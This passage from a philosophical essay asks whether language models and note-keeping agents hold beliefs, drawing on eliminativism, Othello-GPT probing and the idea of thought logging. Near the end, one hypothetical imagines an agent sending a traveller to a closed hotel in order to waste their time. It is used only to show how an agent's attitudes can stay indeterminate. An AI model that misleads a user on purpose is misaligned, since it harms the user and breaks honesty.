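This reply works better for saved notes than for the prompt about the hotel. The user typed that prompt, so it is more like something the model has been told. If the model believes it, the belief is more plausibly the state that results from reading it, and in a transformer that state is spread over the vectors of several tokens. An agent that saved the sentence to its own file, loads it every time and acts on it is harder to separate from that file, although the usual objections to Otto's notebook still apply.

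### What follows for people?

A person whose brain worked like Network A could keep a diary. The entry "The hotel is closed" would be separate and readable, but the brain would store its other information as before, and the case for eliminativism about that information would be just as strong. Common sense also ascribes beliefs to people who have never written anything. Even if a diary can be part of someone's mind, the only separate beliefs it adds are those written in it, so a text store could at most answer the argument for beliefs that are written down.

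The philosopher Paul Churchland drew eliminativist conclusions from speculations about such networks, which he took to be the best current model of the human mind and brain. The Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026) points out that his framework applies to artificial networks whether or not he was right about the brain. Conversely, a discovery about an agent's files bears on human memory only if human memory contains something similar.

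A modular text store might answer the argument. Smolensky suggested that people store explicit rules as sentences and retrieve them one at a time. If a brain worked entirely this way, it would be a network that implements a sentence store, and Ramsey and colleagues exempt networks that merely implement such a store from their argument. Language agents show that a neural network can make good use of stored sentences, but only evidence about people could show that brains do the same.

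On a two-level view, the common-sense picture of beliefs as separate states would be right about only some beliefs. Once the thinker adopts "The hotel is closed" as a premise, it is a separate state at the upper level. The knowledge that closed hotels have no guests remains at the lower level, spread over weights or synapses.

Whether the lower-level knowledge still counts as belief depends on how wrong a theory can be about something that exists. The philosopher William Lycan, whom Ramsey and colleagues quote, would give up "fairly large chunks" of the common-sense theory and still call the states beliefs. They object that by this standard phlogiston exists too, because we could say it is oxygen and early chemists were very wrong about it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the case for lower-level beliefs. Chemists thought that burning things released phlogiston, but burning things take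 up oxygen, so the two have opposite roles. Unwritten knowledge about hotels keeps much of the role of a belief, since it lasts and guides what the model says and infers.

Egan defends beliefs without appealing to a modular text store. She argues that states can be discrete in one science without having discrete counterparts at a lower level. For example, geneticists can treat the gene for sickle cell anaemia as a distinct cause even if the chemical structure behind it has no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because biochemists traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in the 1950s, but her general point doesn't depend on it. If she is right, the 1990 argument fails for people whether or not they write anything down.

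### Theories that don't depend on separate states

Goldstein and Levinstein judge belief by internal representations and dispositions to act, and they look for the representations in a model's activations, not in its text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A classifier could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers edited the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. On this approach, the sentence about the hotel would matter if it led to a representation of that kind and to suitable actions, such as declining to book a room.

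The file could still ease some of Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts about agents. One doubt is that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, which saved notes partly fix. Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that people believe something only if they can change their minds in response to strong evidence. They suggest that because a model's weights are fixed, only its occurrent beliefs might pass this test. A file that the agent can edit would add states that both last and respond to evidence. But keeping notes separate doesn't solve their most serious worry, that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter what a model does.

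In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) say researchers should start from behaviour in varied conditions. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They doubt that current tests of activations can tell belief from acceptance, which means treating something as settled for practical purposes, whether or not one believes it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance can vary with what is at stake. If the model believes the hotel is closed, seeing a receipt from last night's guest should weaken that belief, but being told in a separate run that a stranded walker needs shelter should not.

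Friedman and Duede would therefore treat a separate, readable sentence as poor evidence of belief until the system had passed such tests. Their list of a model's environmental conditions includes the weights as well as the context window, so it doesn't mark where the thinker ends. Only the placement of the context window in the environment sounds like the level objection.

Friedman and Duede also describe experiments by Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models read or debated more, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede think researchers can report such results without deciding whether models believe anything. This approach is a sensible way to predict what a model will do, but it leaves open the question about separate causes,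 on which the 1990 argument depends.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, start from the everyday observation that models answer questions and argue that answering presupposes a network of beliefs and intentions. They would presumably say that the model believes many of the unwritten premises about hotels. The coverage objection then wouldn't count against their view, but they also wouldn't need the text store to attribute beliefs to the model.

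*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, questions Chalmers's idea of "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes, because the evidence may not always fix one set of attitudes. It draws on an old argument from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson that several incompatible sets may fit an agent equally well. Suppose the agent whose note says the hotel is closed sends a traveller there. It may believe the note and want to waste the traveller's time, or it may want to help and not believe the note. More observations might settle this case, but according to the argument, some such cases could remain open whatever we observed.

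We can read a file of notes as a ready-made thought log only if we assume that the notes express beliefs rather than suppositions, and that they have their ordinary meanings for the system. According to the abstract, we must either stop treating attitudes as whatever best makes sense of an agent or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation. A defender of the text store can take the first option, because on this proposal beliefs are particular sentences with particular effects. The defender must then show that those effects fit what the sentences ordinarily mean.
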